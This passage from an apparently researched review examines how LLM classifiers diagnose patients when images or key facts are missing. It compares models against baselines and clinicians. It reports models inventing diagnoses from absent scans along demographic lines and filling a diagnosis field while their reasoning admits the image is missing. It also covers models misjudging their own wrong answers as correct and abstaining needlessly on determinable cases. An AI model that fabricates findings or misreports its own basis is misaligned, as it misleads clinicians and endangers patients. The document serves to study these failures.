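| Skin mole, white woman, 65 | Melanoma, 5% | Melanoma, 30% | Benign mole, 1% |
| Skin mole, Black man, 65 | None | Seborrhoeic keratosis, 58% | None |
| Chest X-ray, Black man, 32 | Sarcoidosis, 43% | Sarcoidosis, 77% | None |
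| Chest X-ray, Black woman, 32 | Sarcoidosis, 13% | Sarcoidosis, 77% | Sarcoidosis, 3% |
| Chest X-ray, white man, 32 | None | Collapsed lung, 54% | None |
| Chest X-ray, white woman, 32 | None | Sarcoidosis, 53% | None |

Claude Opus 4.7 declined to diagnose in most conditions and never diagnosed from a missing brain scan. The diagnoses it did give were mostly for a few kinds of patient. In one of the answers that named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, the diagnosis field read "suspected, based on demographics and classic pattern", although the model had no scan that could show a pattern.

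GPT-5.4 named diseases for every description and every kind of image. When the brain scan was missing, it most often diagnosed multiple sclerosis in young white patients and a tumour in older white patients. When the skin image was missing, it tended to diagnose melanoma in older white patients and seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, in older Black and brown patients.

Gemini 3.1 Pro left the diagnosis field empty in at least 97% of answers for every described patient, but in *Mirage*, Gemini 3 Pro often named a disease in response to nearly the same prompt. The newer model may be less prone to guessing, but Vohra's answer form also included a question about whether an image was present, which may have made a diagnosis without one less likely.

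Vohra measured these shifts with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution and 1 when they share no answers. Adding "I am a 65-year-old white man" shifted Claude's answers about the mole by 0.83. Three rewordings of the prompt that had produced the most invented diagnoses differed from one another by at most 0.08. For GPT-5.4, the largest shift from a patient description was 0.59, and the rewordings differed by at most 0.04.

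When Vohra replaced "skin mole" with "skin lesion", Claude's melanoma diagnoses for the older white man fell from 94% to zero because it declined all 100 times. GPT-5.4 hardly changed in the same kind of test, giving an older brown woman seborrhoeic keratosis 62% of the time for a "mole" and 65% for a "lesion". An auditor who had tried only "skin lesion" would have found no fault with Claude in this case.

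Real disease patterns could have produced these associations. Melanoma is more common among older white men, and sarcoidosis is more common among Black Americans than among white Americans. Vohra points out that the experiment cannot distinguish a learned stereotype from a learned base rate. But an accurate base rate would not justify labels this lopsided, because most moles are benign at any age and sarcoidosis is uncommon in every group, although people who have a scan are more likely to be ill than people in general. Swapping the patient's identity in a complete case is a different test, because the model then also receives clinical evidence that could outweigh the base rate.

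### A filled diagnosis field beside an honest explanation

A standalone classifier's output usually goes into a database, and software may read only the diagnosis field. Vohra therefore compared that field with the written reasoning in the same answer. Claude diagnosed the older white man with melanoma in 94 answers. In 62 of these, it acknowledged in its reasoning that the image was missing but still put a diagnosis in the field, often with a qualifier such as "pending dermoscopy" (examination of the skin under magnification).

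Claude gave the other 32 diagnoses with no such acknowledgement and left the diagnosis field empty in the remaining six answers. A person who read only the reasoning would have counted 68 of the 100 answers as refusals, while a program that read only the diagnosis field would have stored 94 melanomas. Claude also answered "true" all 100 times to the form's separate question about whether an image was present.

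GPT-5.4 gave young Black men a diagnosis in 77 of 100 answers, and none of those 77 answers mentioned the missing X-ray.

Claude ran without extended reasoning, because Anthropic's software switches it off when a developer forces the model to fill in a form, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned at a medium setting. Claude might have noticed the missing image more often if it had reasoned first, but a developer who wants a label in a fixed format may well use the same setting.

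### Prompts that misstate what is attached

Vohra's prompts and the *Mirage* prompt for diagnoses all included a line stating that there was one attachment when there was none. Asadi and colleagues included this line to imitate the information that software adds when a user uploads a file. A similar line could remain in a hospital system's prompt if the image were lost on its way to the model.

The prompt line saying that an image is attached is false. A model that accepts this line is relying on the user's false statement that the image exists, and invents only what the image shows. Results obtained with the line therefore reflect both the model's reliance on the prompt and its tendency to guess.

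Mirages also occur without the line. The average rate of more than 60% in *Mirage* came from questions that omitted it, although those questions did presuppose an image. Adding an instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data", which was meant to keep answers honest, raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. Asadi and colleagues also found that the companies' consumer chat applications detected missing images more often than the direct connections that developers use. Stating the number of attachments largely removed this advantage. Vohra used the line in every prompt, so *Hearsay* does not show how much its results depend on it.

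A missing file is the easiest gap to catch, because software can check for the file before calling the model. A scan that does not show the relevant part of the body would still pass that check.

In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) covered the lesion in 200 photographs of skin and asked MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, for a diagnosis. The model abstained for only 12% of the photographs and defaulted to basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, for the rest.

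When the prompt told the model to describe the visible features before deciding, it abstained 72% of the time. The instruction also raised accuracy on one set of unmasked photographs from 16.7% to 24.8%, so it did more than make the model refuse. The share of attention that went to the image while the model wrote its answer rose from 2.85% to 3.98%. Attention is the internal weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes. The paper cautions that it has not shown the model's decisions depended on the image.

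MedGemma-4B also overused the label "basal cell carcinoma" when the lesion was visible, giving it to nearly all the patients with lupus. Its behaviour on masked images therefore partly reflected a general tendency to choose that label. The model is far smaller than those in *Hearsay*, so its abstention rates are a poor guide to theirs. Even with the better prompt, it gave a diagnosis for 28% of the hidden lesions.

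### When a missing fact changes the answer

A classifier that abstained whenever anything was missing would be nearly useless, because clinical records are rarely complete. The CHADS₂ score shows why only some gaps matter. Doctors use it to estimate stroke risk in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for a previous stroke or brief, stroke-like attack. A total of 2 or more means high risk.

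Suppose a 65-year-old patient has high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes, and nobody has recorded whether the patient has had a stroke. The score is 1 without a past stroke and 3 with one. The threshold for high risk is 2, so the record does not determine whether the risk is high. If the record instead mentions a past stroke and nothing else about the patient's history, the score is at least 2, so the risk is high whatever the missing items are.

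Let S_min and S_max be the lowest and highest totals that the known facts allow, and let T be the threshold. The known facts determine the answer if S_min ≥ T or S_max < T, and leave it open if S_min < T ≤ S_max.

*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to 16 clinical scores, including CHADS₂, using 94 short cases. The information was complete in 32 cases, incomplete but sufficient in 30, and insufficient in 32. Eight models had to answer "Met", "Not met" or "Unable to determine". Each model received cases only for scores whose rules it had first explained correctly, so its wrong answers were unlikely to come from ignorance of the rules.

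The study used three prompts. The first asked only for the answer, and the second told the model to think step by step. The third added a warning that the user would face prison for any mistakes, and told the model to choose "Unable to determine" if unsure. The table gives accuracy for all eight models combined.

| Prompt | Complete | Incomplete but sufficient | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 98% | 89% | 44% |
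| Step by step | 99% | 90% | 55% |
| Step by step with warning | 99% | 86% | 64% |

The models were nearly perfect when they had every fact, but with the first prompt they gave a verdict in more than half of the cases that had no determinable answer. GPT-5.2 did worst, recognising only 11% of these cases as indeterminable. Step-by-step reasoning raised this to 57%, and the warning did not raise it further.

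Greater caution sometimes led models to abstain unnecessarily. With the warning, Llama 4 Maverick recognised 86% of the insufficient cases, the highest figure in the study, but answered only 62% of the incomplete but sufficient cases correctly. Watanabe and colleagues found a moderate negative correlation between the two accuracies (−0.45) and conclude that reducing one kind of error inevitably increases the other. In their own results, however, Gemini 3 Pro improved from 43% to 67% on insufficient cases and stayed at 100% on sufficient ones.

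The models were also poor at detecting their own errors. In a separate session, the researchers showed each model its previous answer and asked whether it was correct. OpenAI's o3-pro judged correct all 32 answers it had given to the insufficient cases under the first prompt, although only 11 were right.

### How the models filled the gaps

A physician classified the 125 errors that the models made with the step-by-step prompt. In 102 of them (82%), the model assumed a plausible value for a missing item. In 18 others, it treated missing information as a reason in itself to abstain or choose the more severe verdict.

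In one example of the first kind, Gemini 3 Pro had to decide whether a man's pancreatitis was severe. The severity score has eight criteria and a threshold of 3. The case gave normal results for four criteria and omitted the other four, all blood values, so the score could be anywhere from 0 to 4. Gemini 3 Pro listed the missing values and noted that at least three of them would have to be abnormal to reach the threshold. It then answered "Not met" because the known results were reassuring.

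GPT-5.2 made the opposite mistake with the Apgar score, which rates a newborn's condition. The known items added up to 7, already in the normal range, and the missing item, muscle tone, could only raise the total. GPT-5.2 answered "Unable to determine" because it could not calculate an exact total.

The pancreatitis answer was wrong by the rules of the test, but it may well have been a reasonable guess, because three abnormal results out of four would be surprising in a patient whose other results were normal. In *ClinDet-Bench*, a verdict is justified only if no possible value of the missing items could change it, whereas under Chow's rule the most likely verdict only has to be probable enough. A hospital might reasonably accept a well-founded 95% probability, but a bare "Not met" doesn't show whether the model calculated the score or guessed half of it.

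Watanabe and colleagues did not test doctors, but they argue that people could in theory score 100% because the task is purely logical. Doctors may also assume there was no stroke when none is mentioned, so the results do not show that the models did worse than doctors would have.

### Removing the most informative clue

Most diagnoses have no scoring rule that determines when the evidence is sufficient. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, instead removed a key fact from each of about 2,000 medical examination questions. They used GPT-4.1-mini to list the key facts in each question, pick the one whose loss would do most to prevent the correct answer, and rewrite the question without it. One version included "abstain" as an answer option.

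When GPT-4.1 had to answer directly, removing the clue reduced its accuracy on questions from AMBOSS, a commercial study platform for doctors, from 76% to 60%, a smaller drop than one might expect. The researchers still counted the original answer as correct, so the 60% includes both sound inferences from the remaining facts and lucky guesses.

Abstention rose only a little. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, abstained on 1.4% of the complete AMBOSS questions and 3.9% of those without the clue. A mid-sized Qwen model from Alibaba went from 14% to 21%. A smaller Qwen model abstained on 37% of the complete questions and 45% of the others, so most of its abstentions had little to do with the missing fact. (The AMBOSS tables list exactly zero abstentions for all four GPT models in every condition. Such a uniform result may come from the scoring method rather than from the models.)

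Annotators reviewed a sample of 49 altered questions and judged that abstaining was the right response to 38 of them. The Qwen models in this check abstained on only 5 of those 38 (13%), and on 2 of the 11 that the annotators considered answerable.

The prompt probably discouraged abstention, because it stated that only one option was correct and asked the model to make its "best effort" to select it. Most of the models were also small, and the most capable ones date from 2025. The experiment shows that adding an option to abstain does not ensure that a model uses it when a decisive fact is missing, but the 13% figure is not a reliable estimate for current models.

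### Cases that unfold step by step

In a clinic, information usually arrives in stages. Doctors call it premature closure when somebody settles on a diagnosis before gathering enough of it.

In *Large language model performance and clinical reasoning tasks* (*JAMA Network Open*, April 2026), Rao and colleagues tested how 21 general-purpose LLMs diagnosed 29 standard cases when given the details of each case in stages, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. Medical students scored the answers at each stage against a reference manual.

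Early in a case, the appropriate output is a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain the findings so far. TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds* reports that the models failed to give an appropriate list more than 80% of the time. Once they had comprehensive data, they gave the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. The study also combined five areas of clinical reasoning into one score. Technology Networks reports that Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest score, 78%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest, 64%. Newer models generally did better.

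The 80% failure rate and the 90% success rate come from tasks that differ in difficulty as well as in evidence, because a list of possible conditions can fall short in more ways than a single diagnosis can. The contrast therefore does not isolate the effect of missing information. The result is still relevant to standalone classifiers, because a model that receives one transcript is often working at an early stage of a case, when several conditions are still possible, and its output format may require a single label.

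The models in that study received each new piece of information automatically, but in other experiments the model has to ask for it. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a case in which the model could request one item at a time or give its diagnosis. It immediately diagnosed septic shock caused by pneumonia, without requesting any laboratory tests, and missed the patient's acute leukaemia.

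A model that submits a wrong diagnosis too early may lack the knowledge to recognise the disease, or it may have stopped before it had enough evidence. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) tested this by taking such cases and supplying the evidence up to the point that annotators had marked as sufficient. Depending on the model, the correct diagnosis then received the highest probability in 49–78% of these cases, which suggests that the model could recognise the disease in those cases but needed more than the added evidence in the rest.

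### Questions that need a follow-up question

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) use "premature closure" more broadly, to mean any unsuitable commitment when the information does not support a safe answer. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and DeepSeek R1.

One experiment removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions and allowed the models to abstain. On 250 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, the models still chose a wrong option 55–81% of the time. A stricter prompt stating that withholding judgement was always safer than guessing reduced the average from about 70% to 48%. This test resembles a classifier whose list of labels lacks the patient's disease. The questions still included all the patient's facts, so the test provides little evidence about how models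 respond when patient information is missing.

A second experiment used 181 health questions that physicians had marked as needing more context but showing no obvious sign of danger. In one question, a patient described recurrent hand tremors with no clear cause. The models answered between 73% (GPT-5.4) and 96% (DeepSeek R1) of these questions without seeking clarification. On another 180 questions that lacked context but suggested a possible emergency, the failure rate was 5–36%. The models responded much more readily to signs of danger than to missing information.

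These figures are not rates of misdiagnosis, because Grok 3's answer to the question about tremors counted as a failure even though it listed several possible causes and recommended follow-up care. The basic prompt also asked for a "clear, direct" response, which does not encourage follow-up questions. GPT-5.4, which had the lowest failure rate, was the judge for the main results. Claude Opus 4.7 also judged the answers and agreed with GPT-5.4 reasonably well (kappa 0.69).

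A prompt that told the models to express uncertainty when they lacked information reduced premature closure by only 4 to 8 percentage points across all 861 questions from this source, some of which had sufficient context. It did not make the models noticeably more hesitant on questions they could answer.

### From deliberate omissions to clinical records

When researchers deliberately withhold part of the input, they know the model's answer cannot depend on it. If a model diagnoses melanoma without a photograph, the diagnosis cannot be based on a view of the skin. Studies of ordinary records can rarely rule out an input this way, because a correct label might rest on the scan, the patient's age or a phrase in the referral letter.

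These experiments do not show how common the problem is in practice, because none of them measured how often hospital software loses an image or how often a transcript lacks a decisive fact. If a model invents a diagnosis for 94% of missing photographs but only one photograph in 10,000 goes missing, the effect is small. But a depression classifier that reads short telephone transcripts may lack important facts for most of its patients.

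Gaps in real records also carry information. Suppose 10% of patients with atrial fibrillation have had a stroke. Doctors record 95% of those strokes, and when there has been no stroke they write nothing. The probability of a past stroke in a patient whose record does not mention one is then

0.10 × 0.05 / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.6%

If a researcher instead deletes every mention of stroke from the records, the probability remains 10%. Assuming "no stroke" when the record doesn't mention one would be wrong for about one patient in 180 in the first situation and one in 10 in the second. An experiment with artificial gaps can therefore exaggerate the harm of filling them in, at least where doctors keep thorough records. Assuming that something unrecorded is absent is more dangerous when nobody asked about it, as with the patient who stopped going to choir.

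Machcha and colleagues removed the most informative clue, which is a harsher test than removing a fact at random. In other respects the experiments were easier than clinical practice. Most of them let the model abstain, whereas a program that accepts only "depressed" or "not depressed" does not. The written cases were also short and tidy, while real notes can contain copied errors and contradictions. To find out how much harm the gaps in ordinary records cause, researchers need to run the models on those records and compare the labels with clinicians' independent diagnoses.

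## Tests on patients whose diagnosis is known

Several research groups have given LLMs the words, records or sensor data of real people and compared the labels with a diagnosis or questionnaire score already on file. These tests did not remove any evidence, so they cannot prove that a particular label was a guess. Guessing can still show in the results if the labels follow a pattern unrelated to the patients or are no more accurate than giving everybody the same answer.

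### Answers that follow a pattern

Lin and colleagues provide the clearest record of patterned answers. They used three collections of transcripts, one from 715 people with aphasia and 352 controls, another from 34 autistic people and 44 controls, and a third from 56 people with depression or related conditions and 133 controls.

The researchers tested the chatbot under four conditions. In two, it labelled the participants directly, either with no set method or by rating each person on a clinical scale, to which the researchers then applied a cut-off. In the other two, it wrote a program to classify them, again with or without the scale.

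The researchers ran five rounds of each direct condition. The table shows the number of rounds in which they noticed a pattern, such as ratings that repeated 3, 2, 1, 0 or used only multiples of 3.

| Transcripts | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aphasia, no scale | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Aphasia, with scale | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Autism, no scale | 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Autism, with scale | 5 | 5 | 0 | No ratings |
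| Depression, no scale | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Depression, with scale | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

GPT-4o produced patterns in at least three rounds of every condition. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, produced no patterns without a scale, but produced them in all five rounds when it had to rate the aphasia transcripts.

A round with no visible pattern can still be guesswork. With the autism scale, o3 had an accuracy of 43.6%, an F1 score of 0.61 and a specificity of zero, which is exactly what labelling all 78 people autistic would produce. (The paper gives a sensitivity of 0.436 for this test, but labelling everybody autistic has a sensitivity of 1. GPT-4o's sensitivity on the depression interviews doesn't fit its other figures either, so the paper's sensitivities are unreliable.)

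The instructions also encouraged guessing. If a chatbot said it could not do the task and asked to run code instead, the researchers told it to use its pretrained knowledge. Some chatbots refused at first, then gave inaccurate labels when pressed. The paper has no direct results for Claude 3.5.

### Accuracy compared with a constant answer

The next table compares the chatbots' accuracy with that of a program that gives everybody the more common label. Each range runs from the least accurate model to the most accurate.

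| Transcripts | Same answer for everybody | Direct, no scale | Direct, with scale | Chatbot writes a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aphasia | 67.0% | 49.0–56.7% | 29.3–66.1% | 60.5–83.5% |
| Autism | 56.4% | 42.1–60.3% | 42.7–49.1% | 61.8–74.0% |
| Depression | 70.4% | 33.3–62.3% | 54.0–70.9% | 51.8–68.1% |

Only 2 of the 23 direct results beat the constant answer. On the autism transcripts, o3 scored 60.3%, three more correct labels than the constant answer among 78 people. On the depression interviews, GPT-4o scored 70.9%, one more correct label among 189, but it identified almost none of the patients with depression.

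GPT-4 made the opposite error on the same interviews. Without the scale, it labelled nearly everyone depressed and had an accuracy of 33.3% and an F1 score of 0.45. That was the highest F1 score of any direct result for depression, but labelling everyone depressed would have scored 0.46.

The programs did better on aphasia and autism, although GPT-4o's first aphasia program got the same score it would have got by labelling everybody aphasic. On depression, no program reached 70.4%. Most of the programs relied on word counts, and they often missed patients who sounded cheerful. One such patient said, "I am pretty happy with the level of education I've gotten."

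The transcripts contain usable evidence of depression. Lin and colleagues cite two earlier classifiers, designed and trained for these interviews, that had F1 scores of 0.84 and 0.91.

### One transcript at a time

The chatbots received each collection as a single file, which makes these results hard to interpret. *From thought to language*, by van der Zande, van Cranenburgh and Tsiwah (2026), gives averages of 1,148 and 1,680 words per person for two groups from the same aphasia collection. At that length, a file covering 1,067 people would contain more than a million words, far more than GPT-4o could take in at once. The model probably labelled many people without having read their transcripts. Those labels were arbitrary guesses, but they show little about how the model would classify a patient whose words it had read.

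Van der Zande and colleagues used Mistral Small 3 to distinguish 34 people with Wernicke's aphasia from 34 healthy controls. It is an open model with 24 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They gave it one response at a time and cleared its memory before the next. The model classified 79.0% of responses correctly. With equal groups, guessing would be right about half the time.

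Mistral Small 3 therefore did much better than the stronger model o3 had done on transcripts from the same collection, but the tasks were not equally hard. Lin and colleagues included every kind of aphasia, not just Wernicke's, in which people speak fluently but often make little sense.

The model was less successful with psychosis, correctly classifying 63.9% of responses from 27 people with schizophrenia or a related disorder and 27 healthy controls. Classifiers trained on grammar and word similarity reached 64.9% at most. Most of these patients had only mild language symptoms, so the transcripts may have contained little evidence of their illness. The model labelled nearly all the responses from people with severe symptoms "schizophrenia".

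The LLM also distinguished aphasia from psychosis in 79.3% of responses, compared with 93.0% for the best trained classifier. The trained classifier's result is doubtful because the two patient groups came from different collections. The same method distinguished the two *healthy* groups 96.4% of the time, so it had probably learned differences in age, recording or transcription. Van der Zande and colleagues argue that the LLM was less prone to this problem because it had not trained on the collections. But the aphasia patients were 40 to 81 years old and the psychosis patients 19 to 37, so the topics they talked about may still have helped the LLM tell them apart.

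*Exploiting large language models for diagnosing autism associated language disorders* reports better results from other autism transcripts. ChatGPT had no labelled examples, but its sensitivity and positive predictive value were more than 10% higher than those of trained text classifiers. The transcripts came from recordings of a standard diagnostic interview, in which an examiner tries to elicit the behaviour that the diagnosis depends on. Ordinary conversation is rarely designed to do this.

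### Symptoms in patients' own words

In a sentence completion test, patients finish sentences about themselves, their families and other people. *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide* (Lho, Park and colleagues, 2025) used such tests from 1,064 psychiatric patients in Seoul. The reference label for depression was a questionnaire score in the moderate range or higher, which 76% of the patients had.

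GPT-4o read each patient's sentences about themselves and answered 1 for high risk of depression or 0 for lower risk. Its AUROC was 0.720. An XGBoost classifier trained on the sentences' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) had an AUROC of 0.841.

The gap is smaller than it looks. GPT-4o gave only yes-or-no answers, and the AUROC of such answers is simply the average of sensitivity and specificity. The trained classifier gave graded scores, so it could also earn credit for ranking patients within each label. When both had to commit to a label, GPT-4o was right for 81.4% of patients and the trained classifier for 82.2%. (GPT-4o's figure covers all the patients, and the classifier's covers the fifth of them held back for testing.)

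The published figures for GPT-4o imply a sensitivity of about 0.90 and a specificity of about 0.54, so the model labelled nearly half of the patients below the cut-off as depressed. These people were also psychiatric patients, and many may have written about distress with other causes.

Models scored highest on patients' messages to their doctors. Kim, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing large language models for detecting symptoms of depression/anxiety*, collected 606 messages from people with diabetes in California. Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model from Meta, had an F1 score of 0.93 without being given any examples. OpenAI's o1 produced almost no false positives, with a PPV of 1.00, but it missed about a third of the positive messages.

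The researchers chose messages in a way that made the task easier. They kept only messages on which both reviewers agreed. Each positive message came from a patient with diagnosed depression or anxiety, had a negative tone and contained a keyword such as "panic" or "stress". Each negative message came from a patient with neither diagnosis, had a neutral or positive tone and contained no such keyword. A keyword search should therefore separate the two groups almost perfectly.

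Kim and colleagues also tested six models on 39 harder messages that contained words for negative emotions. DeepSeek R1 had an F1 score of 0.84, but the other five, including Llama 3.1 405B, scored between 0.52 and 0.70. Four models found over 90% of the positive messages, but roughly half of their positive labels were wrong. A patient worried about a blood test, for example, may use the same words as a patient with an anxiety disorder.

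### Numbers in place of words

*From Classification to Clinical Insights*, by Englhardt, Ma and colleagues (2023), reports an early test with sensor data. They gave LLMs 28 days of measurements from students' phones and fitness trackers, including sleep, steps and phone use, and asked them to decide whether each student was depressed. The researchers made the task easier by leaving out students with borderline questionnaire scores.

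GPT-3.5 answered "No" every time, which was correct for half of the 90 cases because the researchers had balanced the groups. Google's PaLM 2 did best, labeling 55 cases correctly (61.1%). Since this was the best result from several combinations of model and prompt, luck may account for much of the difference from the 50% expected by chance. When the researchers asked for a severity rating instead, all three models gave the middle of the scale every time.

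The classifiers that the researchers trained for comparison classified 51.1–58.9% of cases correctly. *PULSE* (2026) describes a larger evaluation of 18 trained algorithms on four collections of sensor data. Many results were near chance when an algorithm was applied to a new collection. Sleep and step counts may contain too little information about depression for any method to do well.

Stronger evidence comes from a newer system, described in *OAK-Mind* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026). The system uses LLMs to judge whether a person's symptoms have improved, stayed the same or worsened since an earlier questionnaire. Four prompts, each with relevant research findings, are used to interpret changes in sleep, activity, movement between places and phone use. A fifth is used to combine the conclusions, and a sixth to turn the result into a questionnaire rating.

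Ji and colleagues report that the system matched or beat the best trained classifiers and improved on direct prompting with all four LLMs they tested. The earlier questionnaire score probably helps a good deal. Each scale runs from 0 to 6, so a person who started at 0 cannot improve and one who started at 6 cannot get worse. The models in the earlier study had no such score.

Other researchers have asked LLMs to predict a future outcome. *Prediction of 12-Week Remission in Patients With Depressive Disorder* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used records of 390 Korean patients who had started an antidepressant. The records included symptom scores, blood tests and whether the patient had improved after two weeks. The models predicted whether each patient's depression would be in remission after twelve weeks. 36% of the patients were in remission by then.

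At its lowest reasoning setting, o1 predicted remission for about 76% of patients, more than twice the actual rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the language models, with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.67. Giving every patient the same answer scores 0.5. Claude's plain accuracy was 65.6%, compared with 63.6% for predicting "no remission" for everybody. Trained classifiers had balanced accuracies between 0.61 and 0.74, so the records probably did not contain enough information for a confident yes or no.

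In *Do You Even Need More Data?*, Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026) tested five small or mid-sized LLMs on 32 real tabular datasets from medicine and other fields. Without labelled examples, GPT-4o-mini had an average AUROC of about 0.72. TabPFN-3 Plus, a model built for tables, did only slightly better after seeing 16 labelled examples. The LLMs gained little from more than 16 examples, but TabPFN-3 Plus continued to improve. It reached 0.845 with 64 examples on the older datasets.

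The scoring method inflates the LLMs' results. Whenever an AUROC fell below 0.5, the researchers subtracted it from 1, so 0.40 became 0.60. They reasoned that a user could reverse the answers of a classifier that ranks people the wrong way round. But a clinic with no labelled patients wouldn't know to do this.

LLMs had a clearer advantage on free text. Across eight datasets with written fields, GPT-4o-mini had an AUROC of 0.687 from the text alone, while TabPFN-3 Plus reached 0.539 with 16 examples. On artificial tables whose columns had no real-world meaning, GPT-4o-mini's scores fell to between 0.53 and 0.61.

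### Ten models and 108 clinicians

The strongest evidence that LLMs can do more than guess comes from *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026). The researchers filmed three psychiatric interviews of about half an hour each. In each, a trained actor improvised the answers of a patient with depression, mania or schizophrenia.

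The task was to rate 100 possible symptoms in each interview as "absent", "present" or "not assessable". Three senior psychiatrists who had contributed to the rating manual watched the videos and agreed on the reference ratings. The 108 clinicians also watched the videos, although most rated only one. The ten LLMs received transcripts and were instructed to rely only on the text. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-5.1, one of the two best models, with each rating decided by majority vote over three runs.

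| Interview | GPT-5.1 | Average clinician | Range of clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.36–0.89 |
| Mania | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.37–0.83 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.36–0.79 |
| All three | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.36–0.89 |

None of the differences in the individual interviews was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Gemini 3 Pro also reached 0.72 overall. Most of the clinicians were still in training, and they had to finish their ratings within 15 minutes of the end of the video. Lenz and colleagues picked the best of ten models on the same three interviews, which tends to exaggerate that model's ability.

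The majority vote also gave GPT-5.1 an advantage over individual clinicians. When each symptom instead received the rating that most clinicians chose, the clinicians did better than GPT-5.1, making 69 errors in 300 ratings (77% correct) compared with its 84 (72% correct).

The errors were also of different kinds. Nine of the 100 symptoms, such as restlessness and odd mannerisms, can only be rated by seeing the patient. GPT-5.1 had only transcripts, so it was sensible to mark 17 of the 27 ratings for these symptoms (63%) "not assessable", though the scoring usually counted this as wrong. It rated the other ten anyway. In the schizophrenia interview, it got all nine wrong.

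GPT-5.1 also overused "not assessable" for symptoms that do not depend on observation. It gave this answer for 19.4% of them, compared with 11.4% for the clinicians' most common ratings. Across all symptoms, it wrongly marked 37 as "not assessable", but it also gave definite ratings for 33 symptoms that the experts considered impossible to assess, about half of all such symptoms. Most of the clinicians' errors (44 of 69) were also definite ratings of symptoms that the experts considered impossible to assess.

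GPT-5.1 answered more cautiously than GPT-5.2, which identified only 11% of undecidable cases under the simplest prompt in the test by Watanabe and colleagues. Differences between the models and tasks may explain some of this contrast, and the instruction to rely only on the text may also have contributed.

The study covers three acted interviews, so it cannot establish how accurate GPT-5.1 would be with real patients. It also tested symptom ratings rather than diagnoses.

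### When definitions help

Because models are more likely to guess when a label is undefined, Lenz and colleagues tested whether giving them the manual's definition of every symptom helped. The average across the ten models fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.61. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro improved from 0.70 to 0.72, but one of Alibaba's Qwen models dropped from 0.66 to 0.53. The researchers suggest that weaker models may lose track of long prompts or struggle when a definition conflicts with what they learned in training, though chance could also explain some of the changes.

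Adding definitions did more harm when the model classified sensor data. When Englhardt and colleagues added the official diagnostic criteria for depression, GPT-4 labelled 98.9% of people as depressed and its accuracy fell to 51.1%. The criteria include low mood, guilt and thoughts of death, which a fitness tracker cannot record, so adding them gave the model no new evidence about the person.

A questionnaire can cause a similar problem. Kim and colleagues had the models rate each message from 0 to 3 on four symptoms and counted a total of 6 or more as positive. DeepSeek R1's F1 score fell from 0.90 to 0.51, and o1's fell from 0.81 to 0.61. The questionnaire was designed for people who answer all four questions. A message that mentions only one symptom, such as severe worry, can total at most 3 if the other three are rated 0, so it falls below the threshold.

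Descriptions are more useful when they explain something in the input. In the speech study, describing how people with each condition typically talk raised accuracy from 79.0% to 85.5% for Wernicke's aphasia against healthy speech. It lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 75.7% for aphasia against psychosis, perhaps because the descriptions were too narrow. For tables, Grushina and colleagues found that providing both real column names and a description of the task raised GPT-4o-mini's AUROC from 0.63 to 0.73. Without the names, the input did not show whether a number was an age or a blood pressure.

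### What separates useful labels from guesses

The next table compares the best LLM with the best trained classifier in each study. The LLMs received one case at a time and had no labelled examples. The figures are accuracies, except those for remission, which are balanced accuracies.

| Task | Study | Same answer for everybody | LLM | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wernicke's aphasia or healthy | van der Zande and colleagues | About 50% | 85.5% | 97.4% |
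| Depression from completed sentences | Lho and colleagues | 76.1% | 81.4% | 82.2% |
| Suicide risk from completed sentences | Lho and colleagues | 53.3% | 73.4% | 71.8% |
| Remission after twelve weeks | Park and colleagues | 50% | 67.0% | 73.7% |
| Psychosis or healthy | van der Zande and colleagues | About 50% | 65.1% | 64.9% |
| Depression from sensor data | Englhardt and colleagues | 50% | 61.1% | 58.9% |

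The LLMs and the trained classifiers tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. This suggests that the amount of evidence in the input matters more than which kind of model is used. Within single studies, too, the same model did better when patients had said more that was relevant to the label. Mistral Small 3 was right more often when people answered open-ended questions than when they described a picture, by 10 percentage points for psychosis with the simpler prompt. Korean patients' sentences about themselves were more informative than those about their families.

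Giving the model one case per prompt probably matters too, but the evidence is indirect because none of these studies tested the same model on the same transcripts both separately and combined. That evidence consists of the patterned ratings, the length of the combined files and the better results for aphasia when a model read single responses.

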